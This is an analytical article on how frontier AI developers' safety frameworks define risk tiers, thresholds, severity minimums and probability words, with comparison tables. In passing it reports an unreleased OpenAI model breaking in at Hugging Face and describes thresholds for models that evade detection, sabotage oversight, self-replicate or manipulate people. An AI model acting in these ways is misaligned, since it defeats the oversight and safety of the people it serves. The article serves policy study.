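# Verbal Risk Tiers in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and How Their Terms Are Defined

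## What a risk tier rates, and where the tiers came from

A risk tier is one of a few ordered, named levels, such as "High" or "Critical", that an AI developer assigns to a model, to something the model can do, or to a danger that may follow from it. Developers use these tiers to rate their frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems among the most capable yet built, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. These models write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the knowledge that makes them useful to a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to make a pathogen.

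Risk tiers are part of safety frameworks, the published policies that set out how developers assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stated safeguards once a model has them. Nine also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development, so a one-word rating can, at least on paper, keep a model off the market.

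It is hard to tell from outside how far the frameworks bind the companies that wrote them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do, or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

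"High" can refer to a model's capability or to the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards, so two careful people with the same evidence can disagree about the model's tier.

### Capability, inherent risk, residual risk

Risk analysts usually describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If a harm has probability *p* over some period and would kill *s* people, the expected loss is *p* × *s* deaths, and the expected loss from several separate harms is the sum of the products. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills a million both come to an expected ten deaths. Many people would still treat these two risks differently, which is one reason to report likelihood and severity separately and not only their product.

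A capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, which is different from both of these quantities. It is one of several causes of the risk.

Suppose that, in tests, people with basic training in biology get much further towards making a known pathogen with model A than with older tools. The extra progress is the model's uplift. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), this finding would put A at High for biology, because OpenAI defines that level by meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The finding does not measure how many people want to make a pathogen, how many of them could get access to a laboratory, or how many others would die.

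Those questions are about inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are counted. To use invented figures, suppose analysts conclude that releasing A without safeguards would add 4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands. The developer then adds safeguards: classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), checks on who gets access, and security against theft of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If together these stop 95 of every 100 attacks that A would otherwise have made possible, the residual risk, which is the risk that remains, is an added yearly chance of 0.2 in 1,000.

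A second developer has a weaker model, B, which falls short of High. Without protections, B would add a risk of only 1 in 1,000. But its developer publishes the weights and users remove any protections, so the residual risk stays at 1 in 1,000. That is five times A's residual risk, even though B is in a lower capability tier.

A high capability tier can also overstate the danger. Even the inherent risk of a High model may be small if hardly anyone who wants to commit such an attack has the money and laboratory for it. The capability test doesn't cover attackers or safeguards, so estimating inherent risk also requires assumptions about attackers, and estimating residual risk requires further assumptions about safeguards.

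The frameworks don't separate these things as clearly as the example does. Google DeepMind's thresholds, as METR quotes them, are capability levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". They are named after capabilities, but Google DeepMind chooses them by inherent risk. Microsoft assigns each capability a low, medium, high or critical "risk level", although its definitions of those levels describe only how much help the model gives and to whom.

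OpenAI most clearly separates a model's capability from the risk that remains after safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), one kind of report covers whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and another covers the safeguards. A committee of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and judges the residual risk. There is no scale for that risk. The group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, so the public gets a named level for the capability and, in effect, a yes or no for the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" described what Astra might be able to do, not the probability of an attack.

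The headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) instead use terms of likelihood, describing one kind of hidden misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend) as "very unlikely" and certain catastrophic harms as "likely to be mitigated". The second phrase describes the risk with safeguards in place. These terms can't be matched to OpenAI's High and Critical because the two companies are answering different questions.

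Sometimes a company assesses something other than an existing model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this because it covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress that the company observes or expects.

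### Risk compared with what others have released

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it, given other developers' models. Suppose one developer has model A, and another publishes the weights of model B. Attackers who cannot access A can then use B for some of the attacks that A would have made possible, so A's marginal risk falls even though A has not changed. This makes marginal risk an awkward standard for a whole industry, because each of ten developers can truthfully report that its model adds little risk to that of the other nine while the total keeps rising.

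Several developers nonetheless take marginal risk into account. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and announce the adjustment. Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that a careful company that paused alone might leave AI development to careless ones. It therefore no longer promises to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. Its Risk Reports are still supposed to cover absolute risk, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers candour about that risk their key aim, even where a model adds little marginal risk.

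Whether a rival's release can change a model's capability tier depends on the baseline in the tier's definition. Meta's earlier framework, as quoted by METR, set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, Meta's model would stay below the threshold if another company had an equally capable one. Its successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses "substantially contribute" instead, which can apply to a model even if others contribute as much. A rival's release also has no effect when the baseline is fixed. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests, for novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

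### An order without distances

Tier names form an ordinal scale, meaning the levels have an order but no stated distances between them. High is above Medium and Critical is above High, but the names would be the same if the first step doubled the danger and the second multiplied it by a thousand.

For this reason, arithmetic on the tiers isn't meaningful. Suppose an analyst numbers Low, Medium, High and Critical from 1 to 4 and adds each model's ratings for biology and cyberattack. One model has Critical and Low, another has High and Medium, and both score 5. But the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 preserve the order equally well, and with them the first model scores 11 and the second 5. With 1, 5, 6 and 7, the first scores 8 and the second 11. Which model scores as riskier, or whether they tie, depends on the analyst's choice of numbers.

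A claim about ordinal levels has a definite meaning only if it stays true under every renumbering that keeps the order. "This model has a higher biology tier than that one" meets this test. Claims about sums or averages of levels do not, and neither do claims about the product of a likelihood level and a severity level.

The order also holds only within one scale. High for biology and High for cyberattack need not be equally bad, and the same word may mark a different level at another company. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for its upper level, while Google DeepMind calls every threshold a "Critical Capability Level". Google DeepMind's first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical.

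An ordinal scale is still good enough for sorting models. To decide which ones need stronger security, a developer only has to judge which side of a threshold each one falls on. It is harder to use the scale to estimate total risk or to judge whether a safeguard has removed enough of it.

### From Anthropic's levels to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first in September of that year, using AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to classify models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the 2023 text equated ASL-2 with current systems and ASL-3 with the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. The levels originally classified models, but a spokesperson told Obsolete that after a revision in October 2024 they referred to increasingly strict safety measures.

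OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023 with the levels Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI used these levels to rate a model both before and after safeguards, so "Medium" alone could refer to either rating. In April 2025 it reduced the scale to High and Critical and used both to rate only capability. METR records that OpenAI had rated o1-preview Medium under the old scale because it could help experts with planning that involved known biological threats. A model with only that ability has no named level under the new scale.

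Both companies had precedents to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong, points to nuclear energy, finance and national security as fields that separate manageable risks from those that call for exceptional precautions.

The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had still not published one. In China, two organizations that were not signatories, the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, published a framework with green, yellow and red zones in July 2025.

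Laws and regulatory codes came next. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, which may have several tiers. The European Union's more detailed Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may also add estimates of risk. In the passages that METR quotes, neither text prescribes the words on the scale or requires a probability for each tier. Companies have mostly met these duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address both the California and EU requirements, keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic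 also deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk outside its main policy.

Meanwhile, the two companies that began with levels have been moving towards written arguments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) introduced the Risk Reports and based its recommendations for the industry on a "strong argument" for safety instead of ASLs. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

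In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, after its findings about Astra and a break-in by one of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* announced work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by mid-November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

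A tier means little without a date because the policies that define tiers are revised so often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The May 2026 version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026), so an unchanged model could fall on one side of that threshold in April and the other in June.

### The scales side by side

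The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the latest in METR's *Published company policies*, and the framework that Meta announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The rows from Google DeepMind to Cohere, except Meta's, follow the texts that METR compiled in December 2025. A dash marks the two frameworks in which METR found no capability thresholds.

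| Developer | Framework | Words on the scale | What they rate | Likelihood stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026) | High, Critical | Capability; a committee judges residual risk without a scale | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Thresholds without ranked names; "low", "very unlikely" and the like in Risk Reports | Capability in the thresholds, residual risk in the reports | In words, in the reports only |
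| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels | Capability, selected by inherent risk | No |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Critical; the earlier version also had moderate and high | Contribution to a threat scenario | No |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high, critical | Capability, under the name "risk level" | No |
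| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical Capability Threshold, crossed or not | Capability | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds, with an emphasis on benchmarks | Test results | No |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | – | Capability, intended use and autonomy together | – |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | – | Malicious use and harmful outputs | – |
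| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Green, yellow, red | Zones of risk | Not in the zone names |

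## How capability tiers are worded and what severity they assume

In the main frameworks, a developer first decides how severe a harm must be to fall under the framework. It then works out how a model might help cause such a harm and describes an ability the model would need. A model's tier depends on whether it has that ability. The developer therefore fixes severity before anyone tests the model, and uses the described ability as a proxy for likelihood, assuming that a harm becomes more probable once a model can help cause it.

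The Preparedness Framework is the clearest example of this design. For each area of capability it tracks, OpenAI sets out a capability threshold, the severe harm that could follow and the safeguards required, but gives no probabilities. OpenAI notes that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. Such harms have no past cases to count, so any probability would have to come from judgment.

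Where the descriptions of harm mention likelihood, they give only the direction of change. OpenAI associates High capability in biology with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks using known agents. A rise in the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be a tenfold increase. A rise from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 would be an increase of only a third, but the added chance would be about eighteen times as large. Readers who compare ratios will disagree with readers who compare expected deaths about which increase is significant.

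### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's general definition of High covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical covers capabilities that bring "a meaningful risk" of severe harm by a route that is new in kind and has no close precedent. The two tiers therefore differ in the kind of risk as well as its size. OpenAI doesn't explain how probable a meaningful risk is, or whether a significant increase is larger than a meaningful one.

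For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what they would have had anyway, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The definition leaves open how much help is meaningful and how many novices must succeed before the model has enabled them, so it can support opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory step with the tools of 2021, and 15 of 100 complete it with the model. One assessor might call the help meaningful because 50% more novices succeeded. Another might conclude that the model hasn't enabled novices to do anything because 85 of them still failed.

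A model can reach Critical in biology by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new agent in Class A of the US Centers for Disease Control, which it describes as having high mortality and spreading easily. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of an agent through connected equipment, without human intervention. That agent can be an existing, regulated one. OpenAI gives no baseline year for Critical, so it is unclear whether a model "enables" an expert who could have developed the threat with the tools of 2021. The company says that spreading the ability to make a new Class A agent could cause millions of deaths, roughly a thousand times its minimum for severe harm.

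The same category covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore get a lower rating than its chemical capabilities warrant.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The definition doesn't specify an attacker or a baseline year. If "existing" means existing when the model is assessed, a rival's release could keep a model out of High by removing the bottleneck first. The associated harm is an upset in the balance between attack and defence, which OpenAI doesn't convert into deaths or dollars. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness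 Framework*, a critical commentary, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for cyber.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a system's defenders don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The definition gives no number for "many". Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, which can't be the intention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at this level in September 2026, paraphrases the definition, leaving out the severity levels and changing "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase is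 easier to meet, because a person who steps in once a day intervenes without guiding each step.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, are more exact. High means that the model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' baseline in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two signs of this. One is a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI leaves undefined. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a baseline of about twenty weeks. Two people with the same company records would be measuring the same thing once they agreed on what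 counts as a generation.

### The numbered tiers of 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses three numbered tiers. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It also describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" that incorporate risk estimates. The published tiers contain no probabilities, death tolls or sums of money, and readers can't work them out from the tiers, though OpenAI may have such estimates internally.

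For biological weapons, Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. For cyber, Tier 3 likewise repeats Critical, but Tier 2 adds to High that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which at least specifies whose abilities the assessor should consider.

The wording stayed the same although the minimum harm fell from thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework to just over 50 here. This is odd if a capability is a proxy for the likelihood of a given harm. Killing 60 people with a toxic chemical takes less skill and material than killing 2,000, so a model could make the smaller attack much more likely while adding little to the chance of the larger one. A threshold chosen for the larger attack could then miss that model. OpenAI could reply that a model below Tier 2 gives too little help with either attack, but it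 doesn't publish that argument. The simpler explanation is that the minimum harm has little influence on how OpenAI words a threshold.

Tier 1 restores a level below High, which the Preparedness Framework had lacked since 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, described the loss of Low and Medium as regrettable because they helped readers compare models on a scale from no danger to critical capability. Tier 1 only partly restores that comparison because it covers a wide range. In biology it runs from "minimal advantage" over a search engine to lowering barriers for experts, and its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. In cybersecurity it runs from help no better than public resources to material assistance in active operations. A model such as o1-preview, which OpenAI once rated Medium, again has a named level but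 shares it with far less useful models.

The examples beside the tiers are sometimes more informative than the definitions. For Tier 2 in biology, they describe information similar to what a person would get from a subject expert, difficult for a non-specialist to find on the open internet or in manuals, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. This is OpenAI's fullest account of "meaningful" help. It also changes the comparison, since it refers to the open internet without a date, while the definition specifies 2021.

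OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and they combine abilities that need not develop together. Tier 2 describes a model that is broadly equivalent to an expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. A model that programs like an expert but hides its actions badly meets half of this description, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that is enough to place it in Tier 2.

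### Contribution to a scenario

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. It then describes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and rates a model by how much it contributes to those scenarios. Meta chose this approach to make the framework last longer, since the outcomes change more slowly than models' abilities.

Meta's current framework has three levels. A model is High if deploying it "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario", and moderate or lower if it has relevant capabilities but could not contribute substantially. It is Critical if just continuing to develop it could make a substantial contribution. It is also Critical if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario, which is the older standard, and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment.

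"Could" excludes little, because almost any capable model could contribute something to some scenario. The threshold therefore depends mainly on "substantially". A model that saves a group nine months of work its members could have done themselves contributes substantially, but not uniquely. If the model instead supplies one missing detail that the group couldn't have found anywhere else, it has uniquely enabled the attack, although an assessor who counts hours or pages of help might not call the contribution substantial.

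Meta presents its levels as ratings of risk before mitigation, but applying the "uniquely enable" branch of Critical requires first judging whether mitigation would work. The same branch includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta can't "adequately characterize or bound". A model can therefore reach the top level because Meta can't estimate the likelihood of harm. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a Critical rating can reflect either known danger or ignorance.

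The scenarios are defined more concretely than the levels. One concerns vulnerabilities in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. The biological scenarios distinguish small cells with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups with high skill. Meta's loss-of-control outcomes, by contrast, are failures of oversight, such as losing the ability to monitor a system in operation. They do not specify deaths or damage, because Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

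Google DeepMind's first level for weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, whereas OpenAI classifies attackers by training and refers to novices. A skilled biologist working alone with little money fits only Google DeepMind's description, and a rich organization without scientists fits only OpenAI's. A model that helped only one of these attackers could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

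### Anthropic's thresholds

One of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns known chemical and biological weapons. It covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. This is narrower than OpenAI's High, which requires only that novices can create a threat, not deploy it. Anthropic doesn't give a baseline for measuring the help, so an assessor who compares the model with a textbook will find more help than one who compares it with last year's chatbots.

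Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons much more precisely. The model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy an agent without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain nearly every term. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and "a small number" means, for example, hundreds. The baseline for comparison is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Two assessors would therefore have the same team and weapon in mind, though they could still disagree about whether the model replaces the specialist or only makes one less necessary.

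The threshold for misaligned systems covers how people use a model as well as what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Because this defines severity as a change in likelihood, an assessor must judge how plausible it is that a system could substantially raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gives no figures for any of these terms.

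The threshold for automated research uses numbers and can be met in two ways. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, research automation plausibly explains the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations.

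Anthropic gives the example of a normal year that brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. By the same calculation, OpenAI's fivefold speed, if it lasted a full year, would give 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. A threefold speed-up would therefore meet Anthropic's test of pace but fall well short of OpenAI's. Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not meet the acceleration test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

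| Threshold | Words that need judgment | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | meaningful, enables, basic | Tools of 2021; known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | enable, expert, highly dangerous | A new CDC Class A agent; no human intervention |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | bottlenecks, reasonably hardened, operationally relevant | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | many, hardened, critical systems, novel | No human intervention; only a high-level goal |
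| OpenAI, High, self-improvement | equivalent, highly performant | A mid-career assistant; researchers' 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI, Critical, self-improvement | superhuman, generational, several months | A fifth of the time taken in 2024 |
| Meta, High | could, substantially contribute | Listed threat scenarios |
| Meta, Critical | could, substantially contribute, uniquely enable, cannot be mitigated | Listed threat scenarios |
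| Google DeepMind, first level for weapons | heightened, severe, low to medium | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, known weapons | significantly, serious potential, catastrophic | An undergraduate degree |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | functionally substitute, could, well-resourced | Hundreds of specialists; AI models of 2023; COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | highly relied on, extensive, moderate, plausible, substantially | None |
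| Anthropic, automated research | expect, plausible, substantially attributable, seems likely | Double the rate; five times the cost |

Most of the anchors for weapons specify who the attacker is, what tools the attacker would otherwise have, or what the weapon can do, but not how much the model must add. The thresholds for AI research do specify an amount, namely research done in a fifth of the time or at double the rate, probably because a company can observe the speed of its own research but not attacks that haven't happened.

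A developer can also set a threshold by naming an existing model. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires extra monitoring when it trains or tests models "of Sol capability or higher" with tools. "Sol" refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyber. Engineers can run the same tests on Sol and a newer model, which is easier than deciding whether a vulnerability is operationally relevant. The comparison doesn't show how dangerous Sol itself is.

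### How bad a harm has to be

The developers also disagree about the minimum harm. An attack that kills 300 people and causes $5 billion in damage makes the differences visible.

| Definition | Harm it describes | The attack with 300 deaths and $5 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident | Severe enough on both counts |
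| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not severe enough, unless grave injuries bring the total into the thousands |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Not severe enough on an ordinary reading |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects | Depends on the reader |

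Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the attack causes six times the required deaths and five times the required damage, and either would be enough. OpenAI also requires that the model "materially contribute", so an assessor could accept the deaths and damage but dispute how much the model contributed. Under the Preparedness Framework, the $5 billion in damage falls short of the bar, as it is a twentieth of even $100 billion. OpenAI says it set this bar high so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

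OpenAI's two documents differ more in their minimums for economic damage than in their minimums for casualties. If "thousands" begins at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's minimum is 40 times as high as the other document's for casualties and 200 times as high for damage. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would cause a quarter of the damage the Preparedness Framework requires, but fifty times what the other document requires.

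Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. Three hundred deaths would be a national tragedy in most countries, but they would not destabilize global systems. Meta's general criterion also seems to exclude harm on this scale, since "devastating" suggests something larger. But Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity includes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and $5 billion is surely a significant loss. Two careful readers could therefore cite different passages of Meta's text and disagree about whether such harm is catastrophic.

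A fixed minimum is also harder to apply before an attack than after it. Suppose a type of attack would kill 300 people 99 times out of 100 and a million people the other time. Its expected toll is 0.99 × 300 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,300 deaths, nearly all of it from the unlikely outcome. The attack falls below the Preparedness Framework's minimum if an assessor judges it by its most likely toll, but far above it if they use the worst possible toll. Anthropic's weapons thresholds take the second approach, since they refer to the potential for catastrophe. None of the four definitions includes a minimum probability for the worst outcome to count.

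### What the filters leave out

A risk must be more than severe for these frameworks to cover it. Meta covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI, which credits Meta's earlier framework as an influence, applies nearly the same criteria to the categories it tracks and also requires that the capability be measurable.

A harm is net new if people can't currently cause it using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as an example. The criterion is meant to exclude harms for which AI makes no difference. However, it is easy to meet, because OpenAI and Meta both count a harm as new even if AI changes only its scale, its cost or who can cause it. States have made biological weapons before, but a novice making one would be new. OpenAI can therefore define High by existing risks and still require the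 outcome to be new. Meta likewise includes large-scale scams, an old crime, on the ground that AI could make them significantly cheaper or faster.

A harm is "instantaneous or irremediable" if people feel it at once or if no feasible measure can repair it. Because either condition is enough, the criterion, read strictly, excludes only harms that are both gradual and repairable, such as a decline in the quality of news that better institutions could reverse. Meta describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering some harms that unfold gradually or are partially remediable. It calls these harms serious and assigns them to other safety processes. Meta says it uses criteria to keep the framework workable and its decisions tied to evidence.

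OpenAI's requirement that tracked risks be measurable may exclude some of the worst dangers because they are hard to test. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological weapons in its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains that outsiders can't fully study the development of nuclear weapons without classified information. OpenAI also moved a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources into the Research Categories, saying its account of the threat was not yet mature. Neither area has a High or Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

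OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion, which it had rated under its 2023 framework, drew the most criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that it would deal with the danger through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

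thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive. He grants that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He points to the company's own earlier definition of Critical, under which a model's content would be "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests.

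The objection is strongest for that extreme case. The harm from ordinary disinformation may well be gradual and partly repairable, but a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could talk an engineer into shutting down a power grid, which would cause immediate harm. OpenAI partly recognizes this, since its Research Category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. Meta's inclusion of long-running scams also shows that manipulation can pass a similar list of filters when a company describes the harm as financial loss.

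OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework as one of four categories of systemic risk. It argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand, and it has set no tiers for them.

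## What words such as "likely" and "almost certain" mean to those who write and read them

A capability tier gives readers little idea of how probable a harm is. When developers judge probability in public, they mostly use words, as Anthropic does when it calls one danger "very unlikely". These words work only if readers take them to mean roughly the probability the writer had in mind. American intelligence analysts noticed in the 1950s that readers often didn't, and climate scientists later had the same problem. Both groups assigned numbers to the words, and psychologists have since tested whether readers interpret the words as intended.

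### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording without noticing that only some of them thought an attack was likely.

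Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but gave up when they saw that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points. "Probable", with "likely" as a synonym, meant 75%, give or take about 12. The two levels below even chances were "probably not", or "unlikely", at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%. Kent was not entirely consistent, since in a note below the chart he explained "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four.

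"Possible" was not one of the five levels. Kent wanted analysts to keep it for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective. "Serious possibility" broke this rule by suggesting high odds without committing the writer to any. Kent's distinction also applies to safety frameworks. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, readers learned that they should prepare for such capabilities but not how probable they were, which matches Kent's use of "possible". The phrase "meaningful risk" in OpenAI's definition of Critical is closer to the 1951 phrase "serious possibility".

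Kent also noticed that stacking hedges can lower the odds a reader infers. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal reader of "we believe it is likely" would multiply them and get about 56%. Writers almost never intend this; they add "we believe" out of modesty. Kent would have ruled that only "likely" expresses the odds.

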